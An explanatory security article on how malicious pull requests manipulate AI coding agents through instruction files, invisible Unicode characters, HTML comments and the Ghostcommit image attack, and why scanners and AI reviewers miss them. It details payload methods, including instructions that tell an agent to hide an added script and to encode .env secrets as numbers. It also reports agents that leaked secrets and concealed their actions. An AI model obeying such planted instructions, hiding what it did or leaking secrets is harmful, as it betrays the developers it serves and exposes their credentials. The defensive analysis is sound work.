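# Detecting pull requests that aim to manipulate AI coding agents

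## Pull requests, coding agents and the three kinds of check

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software repository, which a developer submits for review before anyone merges it into the main version of the project. Reviewers see it mainly as a diff, which shows the lines and files added, removed or changed. They have long worried about what the new code would do when run. Now they also have to consider how the changes could affect a coding agent, which is a language model with tools that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. Because the agent reads the repository, a contributor can put instructions there for it to find. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a text file pointed an agent to instructions inside an image.

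The harm a manipulated agent can cause depends on what it is allowed to do. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, notes that agents can run shell commands, install packages and push code, and that many developers let them do all this without asking for approval. Three kinds of check can catch a bad contribution: static scanners, which inspect files without running them; AI reviewers, which are language-model systems that comment on, approve or block a pull request; and human reviewers.

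### One contribution, from review to the agent's commit

Suppose an outside contributor opens a pull request that fixes some typos in the documentation and adds a paragraph to AGENTS.md, which is an instruction file (a repository file that coding agents load as project guidance). The new paragraph looks like one of the project's build rules, but it contains the payload, the part of a contribution that causes the harmful behaviour.

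During review, the checks can examine the diff. It contains only prose, which doesn't run, so nothing in it would do damage if someone ran the program. Once a maintainer merges the request, every developer who updates their copy gets the paragraph, and only the version history still shows that an outsider wrote it.

Perhaps weeks later, one of those developers asks an agent to repair an unrelated test. The agent loads AGENTS.md and follows the paragraph as guidance. If the harm consists of running a command, it may be over within that session. It may also end up in the agent's own commit, as a weakened check or an unneeded dependency, under a trusted colleague's name.

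Checks have two opportunities to catch manipulation, both poor. When the pull request is reviewed, the content that could manipulate an agent is present, but no agent has acted on it yet. By the time the agent commits, the resulting changes are visible, but there is usually no trace of what caused them. OWASP is pessimistic about catching manipulation at this later stage. It says agents routinely change lockfiles, build settings and tests without being asked, and reviewers focused on the requested change miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding but gives no figures.

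An AI reviewer also reads the contribution, and does so before the merge, so an attacker can target the reviewer itself. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on AI agents in automated build pipelines, points out that such agents must read descriptions and comments from strangers while they hold a repository token and can run shell commands.

### How an agent builds its context

A language model bases each step on its context window, the text and images available to it at that point. The harness, which is the software around the model, controls what goes into the window. Anthropic's documentation describes this process for its own coding agent, Claude Code. The agent gathers context, takes an action and checks the result, and whatever each tool returns is added to the window and shapes the next step.

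Much of the context window fills before the agent opens any source files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code collects the instruction files named CLAUDE.md from the working directory and every directory above it and joins them, with the nearest one last. These files can import others through a chain of up to four hops, so a two-line CLAUDE.md may bring in a README and a workflow guide. If the project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code loads AGENTS.md by default. It loads instruction files in subfolders only when it accesses something else in the same folder.

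Other vendors' agents work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex reads AGENTS.md files before it starts work, from the project root down to the current folder, and stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit (32 KiB unless the user changes it). According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), Copilot's agent accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. A contributor who edits one AGENTS.md file may therefore reach users of three companies' products.

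Once the task begins, an agent told to fix a failing test runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source, opens and edits it, and runs the tests again. At each step it reads text that someone else may have written, such as code comments, documentation or error messages. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-reading tool also returns PNG and JPG files as images the model can see, and notebooks with their cell outputs. By default, the harness reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output. When a successful result is too long to include whole, the model gets a preview and a file path.

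### Why the model can't keep data and instructions apart

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. He wrote the piece because he kept meeting security professionals who thought prompt injection was a familiar problem that they already knew how to fix.

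The familiar problem is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's text straight into its query, so a visitor can type SQL that the database will execute. The solution is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the fixed query and the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command.

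That fix can't be applied to a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, and the vendor's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's README are all just earlier tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data, or label the data as such. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely to work, but doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability. He is even more wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a sentence.

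Instruction files make this odder. Anthropic delivers the content of CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message. Even a model that could separate data from instructions perfectly would go on following a malicious line in that file, because the file is *supposed* to contain instructions. What is wrong with the line is who wrote it and why, and the model can't read that off the words. (Anthropic also warns that the model may not comply with everything in the file. This is poor comfort, since an attacker may only need it to comply once.)

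### What a static scanner can match

Static scanners work at roughly three depths. The shallowest looks for characters or text patterns, such as a string shaped like a password or a character that doesn't belong in source code. It can search any text file, but it doesn't interpret the matches.

A scanner can parse code into a syntax tree of its grammatical parts, such as functions, calls and arguments. It can then look for all calls that pass a non-constant argument to a dangerous function, and ignore comments that only mention the function.

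Data-flow analysis also follows values through the program. For SQL injection, the rule specifies a source, where outside data comes in (such as a field in a web form), and a sink, where that data could do harm (the call that sends a query to the database). Suppose one function stores a visitor's input in a variable, another adds it to the text of a query, and a third sends the query. The scanner traces the input through all three functions and raises an alert unless a step along the way makes it safe.

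A rule for SQL injection has nothing to match in the AGENTS.md paragraph, which contains no function calls or variables. There is also no path from source to sink, because the harmful step is a model's choice of action in a later session, which isn't in any file. A text pattern can search the paragraph, but it needs a list of suspicious wordings, which is the filter David C warns about.

OWASP recommends a cruder rule that does work: automatically flag every pull request that touches a known instruction file, and require explicit approval for any change. The flag needs only a list of file names, so the tool doesn't have to understand English. But people must read every flagged change, and presumably most of those changes are harmless.

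### What an AI reviewer and a person receive

An AI reviewer can read the paragraph as English, which is its great advantage over a scanner. It gets at least the diff, and usually the title and description that the contributor wrote. GitHub's Copilot code review can also search the whole repository for context, but GitHub notes that the review is more limited if an organisation has switched off the machines this runs on and supplied none of its own. Copilot also skips logs, SVG images, and dependency files such as package.json.

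Copilot's reviewer also takes instructions from the repository. In June, GitHub (2026) removed a limit that stopped the reviewer from reading past 4,000 characters in its own instruction files, and let administrators exclude chosen paths from its view. In July, GitHub (2026) added REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md to the files it takes instructions from. The reviewer reads such instructions from the branch under review, so it uses the contributor's version. GitHub advises users to add a human review because Copilot may miss problems.

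A human reviewer sees a web page with the title, the description, the discussion, the results of the automatic checks and the diff for each file. Reviewers know things about a project that aren't written in any file, such as that nobody on the project has ever used a build step that the pull request calls mandatory. But they also get tired, and the page doesn't display everything a pull request contains.

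### The reading difference

Let A be the set of everything the agent reads and R the set of everything a given check reads. A file read in two forms, such as a picture and raw bytes, counts as two different items. The reading difference, A ∖ R, is everything the agent reads that the check does not.

A check cannot distinguish harmful from harmless content in A ∖ R. If a harmful and a harmless contribution differ only within A ∖ R, the check receives the same input for both, so it must pass both or flag both. An AI reviewer whose answers vary from run to run will flag both equally often, however capable the model is.

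In practice, it is hard to determine exactly what A contains. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md when it loads the file at the start of a session, but the agent can see them if it later opens the file with its reading tool. Whether a comment is in A can therefore vary from session to session. A also includes command output that doesn't exist yet at the time of review. A cautious defender would include in A anything that any plausible session might read.

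The table compares an agent that has Claude Code's tools with the three checks. The column for AI reviewers is based on Copilot's behaviour where GitHub documents it.

| Input | Coding agent | Static scanner | AI reviewer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Loaded as guidance | Characters and patterns only | Text of the diff; may also obey the file | Changed lines |
| Source code | Read when the task needs it | Patterns, syntax, data flow | Diff, perhaps the whole repository | Changed lines |
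| PNG or JPG image | Seen as a picture | Bytes, if anything | Depends on the product | Picture, if the page shows it |
| Dependency file, log, SVG | Read when the task needs it | Only if a rule covers the format | Skipped by Copilot | Changed lines, if opened |
| Output of a later command | Read during the session | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A check can also fail by reading the payload and misjudging it. The AI reviewer reads the plain-English paragraph in AGENTS.md and takes it for an ordinary project rule. Both failures let the pull request pass, but a tester can tell them apart by giving the check the payload in the form the agent receives. If the check now flags it, the cause was the difference between what the check and the agent read, and the fix is to show the check more or let the agent load less. If the check still passes it, the defender needs a check with better judgment,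 or at least more knowledge of the project.

A payload that an attacker has split across several pull requests is hard to classify, because the check may well have read every part, but never together. For practical purposes, this case belongs with the reading difference.

### Manipulated agents and planted vulnerabilities

A contributor may also plant an ordinary vulnerability, for example by deleting the line that checks whether a user may see a record. This works even if no agent reads the pull request. The flaw is in the code and does harm when the program runs, so syntax and data-flow rules may be able to detect it. Some of the evidence in later sections concerns planted vulnerabilities like this. It applies only partly to manipulation, because a reviewer that reliably notices a missing permission check may still miss a sentence addressed to an agent.

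A code scanner may have nothing to match in AGENTS.md, but if the manipulated agent then commits a vulnerability, the scanner can check that commit for the kind of flaw its rules describe.

### How to measure a check

The detection rate is the share of harmful contributions that a check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless contributions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged contributions that are harmful. It's the figure maintainers notice most, because it determines how often an alert is worth investigating.

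The reading difference limits the detection rate. Let *r* be the share of harmful contributions whose payload lies in R, and *j* the share of those that the check flags. Ignoring flags raised for unrelated reasons, the detection rate is *r* × *j*, so it can't exceed *r*. For example, if 40% of payloads are in images that a reviewer never opens, the reviewer's detection rate can't exceed 60%, however good its judgement.

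Precision depends on something outside the check altogether, namely how common harmful contributions are. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and a harmful share *p* among all contributions,

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% has a precision of about 98% on a test set where half the contributions are harmful. On a project where 10 in 10,000 pull requests are harmful, the same check catches 9 of them but also flags about 200 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 4%, and the maintainers will be tempted to stop reading the alerts.

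## Invisible characters in agent instruction files

Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but are still part of the text a language model receives. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes using them to hide text in the instruction files of both coding agents. Pillar Security, the AI security company where Ziv Karliner works, named the attack the "Rules File Backdoor" because users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, call their instruction files rules.

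### The demonstration and the vendors' replies

Karliner wrote a Cursor rule file that looked like ordinary advice on writing HTML. Invisible characters in the file contained further instructions that presented a harmful step as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it. When he asked for a simple HTML page, the agent added a script tag that loaded code from an attacker's site and did not mention the tag in its reply. Karliner showed that the same attack worked in GitHub Copilot, and that the hidden characters stayed invisible on the page where GitHub users review pull requests.

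Karliner doesn't say how many times he tried the attack, so his post shows that it can work but not how often. His claim that the attack goes undetected through both generation and review is also too strong, because the script tag is plain visible text and looks odd in a page that was supposed to be simple HTML. He advises developers to look for unexpected references to outside resources, but that means reading every line the agent writes in every later session, because the rule file stays in the repository and often survives forks.

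Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and on 8 March, after a fuller demonstration, that it was not a vulnerability on Cursor's side. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's position is at least coherent, since a user can see the script tag in a suggestion. Cursor's is harder to defend, because users can't reasonably take responsibility for text they aren't shown. Karliner's timeline, which runs to May, lists no later answer from Cursor.

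### Trojan Source

Attacks that exploit differences between stored and displayed text are older than coding agents. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson showed that a file can look like one program to a reviewer but compile as another. In their announcement, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021), they noted that critical open-source projects rely on people reading all new code.

The attack uses invisible Unicode controls that change the order in which text appears. These controls exist to support languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left. If a file contains a right-to-left control, then the letters a, b, c, then a closing control, the screen shows "c b a". Attackers put the controls inside comments and strings, where most compilers tolerate them. In one Python example, a reviewer sees a function that takes 50 from an account holding 100. The word "return"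 seems to be part of a comment, but in the stored order it comes after the comment, so the function returns before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100.

A model that receives the file's text also gets it in stored order, so in this attack the machine receives the true program while the person sees a false one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this to harnesses that ask for permission before running a command, where the operator may approve a different command from the one on the screen.

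Boucher and Anderson also looked for real cases. GitHub used their search pattern to check more than a billion commits from 2021 for unclosed direction controls, and 7,444 commits matched. Of the results, 98.8% were false positives, and developer tools that insert the characters incorrectly probably caused most of them. The remainder included a security tool's test example and experiments by people who had received the researchers' confidential warning. The pattern flagged fewer than one commit in 100,000, but its precision was still only about 1%. Boucher and Anderson caution that a check in a compiler or editor would not necessarily be this imprecise.

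The Rust compiler now gives an error for unescaped direction controls, and the GCC compiler warns about their misuse by default. Java's maintainers considered such characters a problem for code editors to handle. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner for files that contain them. Karliner's hidden text went unseen on GitHub more than three years later, so other kinds of characters presumably hid it. He mentions zero-width joiners as well as direction marks, and links to material on tag characters.

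### Why the model receives what the screen leaves out

Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Four classes matter most here.

| Class | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, among others | Joining emoji; shaping letters in Indic scripts |
| Direction controls | U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English |
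| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | A few flag emoji |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choosing between forms of one character |

Unicode tag characters mirror printable ASCII (the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard), and virtually no font displays them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). Each tag character's code point is that of its ASCII counterpart plus hexadecimal E0000.

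To display a file, a program decodes its bytes into code points, applies any controls and draws a shape from a font for each character. Invisible characters disappear only at the drawing stage, which a language model's input skips. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, works on the stored text, so invisible characters reach the model unless the harness or the vendor removes them first. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tokenizers typically turn each variation selector into a fixed block of several tokens.

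A model can receive these tokens without understanding them. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a 2025 post on another code editor, reports that Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to register the tag characters but couldn't yet interpret them as instructions. When the editor used Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead, its agent followed hidden text in a file that looked empty and called a web tool.

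### How often models follow hidden text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measures how often models follow hidden instructions. Graves asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions. In each question, he hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Some runs let the model execute Python. Some also included a hint about the hidden text, ranging from the code points alone to full decoding rules. Across 8,308 answers, Graves counted how often a model gave only the wrong answer that the hidden instruction specified.

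Models given neither Python nor a hint followed the hidden instructions at most 1.1% of the time. With Python but no hint, the rate was 0 to 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98 to 100%, usually because the model wrote a short program to decode the characters.

A coding agent normally has such tools. It usually won't have a hint, because a reviewer would be unlikely to approve a visible sentence explaining how to decode invisible characters. The 0 to 11% range is therefore the better estimate for a file like Karliner's. It may still be too low, because Graves's models were also given a plain question that competed with the hidden instruction, whereas a rule file is where an agent normally gets instructions. Even a rate of a few per cent adds up when a whole team loads the same file every day. The tested models are also no longer current (the newest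 from OpenAI was GPT-5.2), and later ones could be better at decoding, refusing, or both.

The results differed by vendor. With Python and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed text in zero-width characters about 70% of the time but almost never followed text in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 reached 100% on tag characters. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, according to Embrace The Red, generally handles tag characters in the model or its API. If so, GPT-5.2's results look like those of a filter that covers tag characters but not zero-width characters.

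### What GitHub and the agents do now

On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) extended its warning to hidden Unicode text in general, and credited Pillar's research. It advises anyone who sees the warning to open the file in an editor that highlights the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. This helps reviewers find hidden text, but they still have to notice the warning and inspect the file, and GitHub did not announce any block on merging.

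GitHub also has a rule that all context for its hosted agents should be visible to the person who starts them. According to its documentation for Copilot's cloud agent, GitHub filters hidden characters out of user input, such as issues and comments. The documentation contains no similar commitment for files in the repository, including instruction files.

Other vendors filter tag characters inconsistently. Embrace The Red found in 2025 that two coding agents, Amp and Amazon Q Developer, removed them before the model received the text, but many other agents did not. Its list of those still susceptible included products or models from Google, Anthropic and xAI. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* cites tests from September 2025 in which the security firm FireTail saw ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude strip the characters from incoming text. The two accounts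 of Claude can both be true if Anthropic filters the text in one product but not everywhere Claude is used. Graves tested the models directly, and Claude still decoded tag characters. A maintainer who doesn't know which agents contributors use can't rely on this filtering.

### Checking the code points

A maintainer can check instruction files for invisible characters with a program that doesn't depend on the agent, needs no language model, and gives the same answer every time. The program decodes the file's raw bytes from the commit and compares each code point with an allow-list for that type of file. If a code point isn't on the list, the program blocks the merge and shows the reviewer the line with the invisible characters written out as codes.

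Take a harmless line that looks on screen like `Use tabs`. The program lists these code points:

`U+0055 U+0073 U+0065 U+0020 U+0074 U+0061 U+0062 U+0073 U+E0068 U+E0069`

A line in an instruction file may appear on screen as `Use tabs`, which is eight characters counting the space, when the file has ten. An allow-list for English instruction files might contain the tab, the line break and printable ASCII (U+0020 to U+007E). The first eight code points pass and the last two fail, so the reviewer sees the last two as escapes, `Use tabs\u{E0068}\u{E0069}`. Both are tag characters, and subtracting E0000 leaves 68 and 69, the hexadecimal ASCII codes for "hi". The reviewer doesn't need to decode them, because an English build guide has no use for tag characters.

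A list of forbidden characters tends to leave out at least one class of them. GitHub's 2021 warning covered only direction controls. A scanner that searches for Unicode's "control" and "format" categories would miss variation selectors, which Unicode puts in a different category. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) records that GlassWorm, which is real malware, hid its code in private-use characters, which are also missing from the table above. Checking which characters are invisible doesn't settle the list either, because the result can depend on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters were invisible when tested in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but cautions that another editor or browser might display some of them. An allow-list rejects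 all of these characters without anyone having to know how they display.

MITRE is pessimistic about prevention and suggests watching for programs that decode hidden text as they run. That suits malware like GlassWorm, whose hidden code must be decoded before it can run. But the model may be able to decode hidden text in an instruction file itself, so there may be no separate decoding program to detect. Prevention is easier for instruction files, though, because they have few legitimate uses for invisible characters.

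A check for invisible characters has to run before any step that cleans the text. If a tool removes the characters first, the check passes the file and no evidence of them remains. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw input with its normalised form and logging every code point that normalisation drops, both before tokenization.

The program should also cover every file that an agent loads as instructions, including imported ones. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (2026) extends the concern to skills, which are folders of Markdown instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Pillar offers a free scanner, and Codacy's *Vulnerability in Rules Files With Hidden Unicode Characters* announced a rule for the static scanner Semgrep. Codacy says the rule "will defeat this exploit" but gives no test results. ASSET's scanner, covered in a later section, also includes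 a character scan.

### Emoji, other scripts and visible deception

The ASCII list would raise false alarms in many projects that use emoji. The emoji for a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and the flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by six tag characters. Graves warns that stripping every zero-width character would break emoji and Indic text, and prefers filters that target the specific patterns used for hiding. He is concerned with filters that silently alter a model's input. A check at review can be stricter because it only flags text for a person to inspect. A maintainer who wants emoji can allow particular sequences, such as the whole Scottish flag, while still rejecting tag characters elsewhere. The project can also leave emoji out of AGENTS.md with little loss.

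Right-to-left scripts are harder to handle. Boucher and Anderson suggest allowing direction controls in comments and strings as long as each one is properly closed, because closed controls can't disturb the code outside. This works less well for an instruction file, which is all prose, because a closed pair could still reorder the words of a sentence. A project that writes its instructions in Hebrew or Arabic will probably have to show reviewers every direction control and accept the extra work.

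Lookalike letters are a related problem. An attacker can replace a letter in a web address with a nearly identical one from another alphabet so that the address leads somewhere else, as heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* explains. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, described a case in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). GitHub's new warning for hidden text didn't help him because nothing was hidden, though GitHub told him the same day that it was working on a fix. He added an automatic check to curl's build process. The ASCII allow-list would catch the foreign letter, but a project that writes its documentation in Russian can't ban Cyrillic.

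A character check can't catch malicious instructions written in ordinary, visible text. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* shows that a single visible line in Copilot's instruction file can lead the agent to add backdoor code to a Go program. Every character in such a line may be on the allow-list. The code-point check can only ensure that the reviewer sees the same text as the agent, and someone still has to judge that text.

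### HTML comments in Markdown

Instruction files are usually written in Markdown, a plain-text format that sites such as GitHub convert into formatted pages. Markdown allows HTML comments, which are visible in the source but not on the formatted page. These comments consist of ordinary printable characters, so the code-point check does not flag them.

The comment is fully visible in a diff of the source, but not in the formatted version of the same file or in a pull request's description, which reviewers normally read in formatted form. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes how Omer Mayraz of Legit Security used hidden comments to influence the answers that Copilot Chat gave to other users. Combined with a second flaw, this let him extract access keys from private repositories. The "Comment and Control" research, discussed later with Datadog's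 AI reviewer, also relied on hidden comments.

GitHub has since closed some of these routes. According to its documentation, GitHub doesn't pass HTML comments in issues or pull request comments to Copilot's cloud agent. AlgeriaTech News' *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation* reports a 2026 fix for another attack, RoguePilot, in which Copilot treated hidden comments as prompts.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* presents Claude Code's removal of HTML comments from CLAUDE.md as a way to leave notes for human maintainers without spending tokens on them, not as a defence against hidden instructions. It is only a partial defence, because the agent still sees comments inside code blocks, and sees the other comments too if it opens the file itself. A maintainer can catch these comments at review by reading instruction files only as source and having the code-point program flag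 `<!--`, the four characters that open an HTML comment.

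## Ghostcommit: an instruction split between a text file and an image

An image stores a sentence as pixels, so a scanner has no code points to compare with an allow-list, and the sentence can only be read by looking at the image. On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit, an attack that exploits this. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes "Nobody looks at images" as their summary of why the attack works.

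Ghostcommit targets the .env file, where many projects keep passwords, API keys and database addresses. Developers normally leave this file out of the repository, so people reading the public code can't see these secrets, but a coding agent on a developer's machine usually can. The attack gets the agent to copy the secrets into new code, which the developer then publishes.

### Two versions of the pull request

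The obvious attack is to tell the agent in plain text to leak the .env file. ASSET tried that on two AI reviewers, CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot. Both flagged the pull request as high severity before the merge, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

ASSET then split the payload between AGENTS.md and a PNG image in the documentation folder. A harmless-looking convention in AGENTS.md directed agents to take a build value from the image. The image contained the actual procedure as ordinary text, readable by anyone who opened it. The agent was to read .env, turn each byte into a number and store the numbers as a constant in the code it was writing.

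The pull request also contained two supporting files, meaning files added to make a harmful change look complete, routine or already checked. Hyrax, which sells code scanning, describes them in its post *Ghostcommit* (2026) as a 50-line validator for the build value and a report on an incident that never happened. Hyrax says the files defeated checks that would otherwise have flagged a convention with no code behind it, but doesn't say which reviewer makes such a check. If either of the two reviewers does, the image was not the only reason the pull request passed.

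The instruction takes effect only after the merge, when a developer asks an agent for something unrelated (in ASSET's example, a module that tracks tokens). The agent loads AGENTS.md, opens the image, and writes the module with a block of numbers near the top. In one run, Cursor with Claude Sonnet produced 311 numbers on its first attempt, and they decoded to the exact contents of the .env file. The developer gets the requested feature, and the numbers look like build metadata. Once the commit is public, the attacker can read the numbers and decode them.

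### Which reviewer flagged which version

The AI code reviewers passed the pull request, and a separate coding agent leaked the secrets later. Press coverage has confused the two. Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub* has a headline about AI code reviewers being tricked into stealing secrets, and Malwarebytes also opens by describing the victims as assistants that review code. Most accounts also leave out the plain-text version of the attack, which makes it look as if the reviewers can't recognise the attack in any form.

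| Version of the pull request | CodeRabbit | Bugbot |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in plain text | Flagged, high severity | Flagged, high severity |
| Convention in AGENTS.md, instruction in the PNG | Passed | Passed, no findings |
| The same, with the words "malicious prompt injection" in the PNG | Passed | Passed |

Only Cyber Security News reports the plain-text results. Hyrax reports the result for the labelled image, and *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports the same result.

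The labelled image is the best evidence of why the reviewers failed. A reviewer with poor judgement might accept a well-disguised instruction, but it is hard to believe that one could read an image labelled as a malicious prompt injection and not comment on it. Both reviewers could recognise the attack, since they flagged it when it was plain text. Almost certainly, neither read the text in the image, so that text was part of the difference between what the reviewers read and what the coding agent read.

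Hyrax identifies the CodeRabbit setting responsible, a default rule that excludes every PNG file from review. For Bugbot, it reports only the outcome. NSFOCUS says both tools skip images by default, which is consistent with that outcome, but it doesn't identify a setting in Bugbot. The exclusion is understandable because most images in pull requests are presumably screenshots and icons, and comments on all of them would be tiresome. Skipping images became dangerous once coding agents started opening them as part of their work.

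Even so, the reviewers could read AGENTS.md and see that it pointed to an image they hadn't opened. A check that hasn't received an image can still detect that an instruction file depends on it and report that the review is incomplete. These reviewers instead treated the missing content as clean.

### Why secret scanners missed the numbers

A secret scanner is a static scanner that searches for leaked credentials, mostly by their format. For instance, an Amazon access key typically has an identifier that starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters and digits, which a text pattern can find in any file. Some scanners also look for strings that seem too random to be words.

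The same identifier starts 65, 75, 73, 65 when written as byte values. This replaces the string with a tuple (a fixed list) of small integers, which plenty of harmless programs also contain. The scanner read every character of the leak, but it would have had to convert the numbers back into text to recognise it.

Other researchers had already got encoded secrets past a scanner. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University got GitHub's Copilot agent to leak four credentials, despite a filter on environment variables, a secret scanner and a network firewall. The credentials were encoded in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the scanner didn't recognise them. The firewall didn't stop them because they left in an ordinary Git push, which a coding agent has to be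 able to make.

### How the agents behaved

ASSET tested the split instruction on agents in three harnesses: Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code. Hyrax reports ten runs each for Cursor and Antigravity but gives no number for Claude Code. Cyber Security News gives the versions.

| Harness | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Leaked the whole .env file |
| Cursor | Composer-2 | Leaked the whole .env file |
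| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | Leaked the whole .env file |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet | Leaked the whole .env file |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leaked the whole .env file |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the whole .env file |
| Antigravity | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets, then deleted them |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Refused |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | Refused |

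Cyber Security News counts eleven combinations but names only these ten. Hyrax reports that Cursor and Antigravity leaked in every run with Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Antipov says Claude Code refused with "the same models" as Cursor and Antigravity, which would include Gemini and GPT-5.5, but the more detailed list has only Anthropic's models under Claude Code.

"Refused" seems to cover two different behaviours. Malwarebytes reports that Sonnet, running in Claude Code, read the convention and explicitly declined because exfiltrating secrets was inappropriate. Sonnet presumably opened the image first, since AGENTS.md reportedly looked harmless. According to Cyber Security News, Opus never engaged with the convention in Claude Code. The secrets were safe in both cases, but an agent that ignores the pointer to the image hasn't recognised an attack, and it might well follow it during a task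 where the build value seemed to matter.

In Antigravity, Opus did compute the numbers and write them into the file, but it then recognised the manipulation and deleted them before it finished. This is better than a leak, but still risky. If anything had committed the file before the deletion, the numbers would have stayed in the version history. A developer who looked only at the final diff would also see no sign of the attack, and the next session would load the same AGENTS.md.

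### Harness against model

NSFOCUS concludes that the attack's success depends "almost entirely" on the development tool. The results for Sonnet do show that the tool matters a great deal, since the model leaked in all ten runs under Cursor and in none under Claude Code. If the tool made no difference, the chance of all ten leaks occurring under Cursor would be 1 in 184,756 (assuming that Claude Code also had ten runs with Sonnet).

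"Almost entirely" is an overstatement, though, because changing only the model in Antigravity changed the result: Sonnet leaked the secrets and Opus removed them. Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models, so these tests don't show what GPT-5.5 would have done there. The useful comparisons are Sonnet across three harnesses and Opus across two, but the Opus comparison is weaker because the version used in Antigravity is unclear.

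A harness has many parts, including the vendor's standing instructions to the model, the words that introduce AGENTS.md, the way the file-reading tool returns images, and the rules on which files need approval. Any of these could explain the difference, and the results don't separate them, so the developer of another harness wouldn't know what to copy. Sonnet's explicit refusal hints that something in Claude Code's instructions may have made the model more likely to object, since a permission rule would have blocked access to .env however the model responded.

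Other evidence suggests that Claude models don't reliably refuse instructions in images. DeepKeep (2026), an AI security company that sells protection against such attacks, announced that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and two OpenAI models had followed instructions in images from public repositories. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker access. DeepKeep's Yossi Altevet says the models would have refused the same kind of attack in text. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that success rates varied between models but includes no figures and doesn't name the harness, so the finding can't be properly compared with ASSET's.

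In research that Techzine describes, a malicious pull request title led Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's reviewer for GitHub, to post an API key and a GitHub token in a comment. The product and the attack were different, but the leak is a reason not to treat ASSET's table as a guarantee for every product with Claude Code in its name.

### What ten runs can't show

If an agent leaks in a share *q* of sessions, the chance that ten test runs show no leak is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. For an agent that leaks in 5% of sessions, that chance is about 60%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten clean runs only rule out leak rates above about 26%. If Claude Code had ten runs with each of its three models, pooling all thirty would lower that limit to about 10%, but only if all three models leak at the same rate, which there is no particular reason to assume.

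By the same arithmetic, the agents that leaked in all ten runs have a true leak rate above 74%. An attacker needs only one leak, so more runs would hardly change the practical conclusion for those harnesses.

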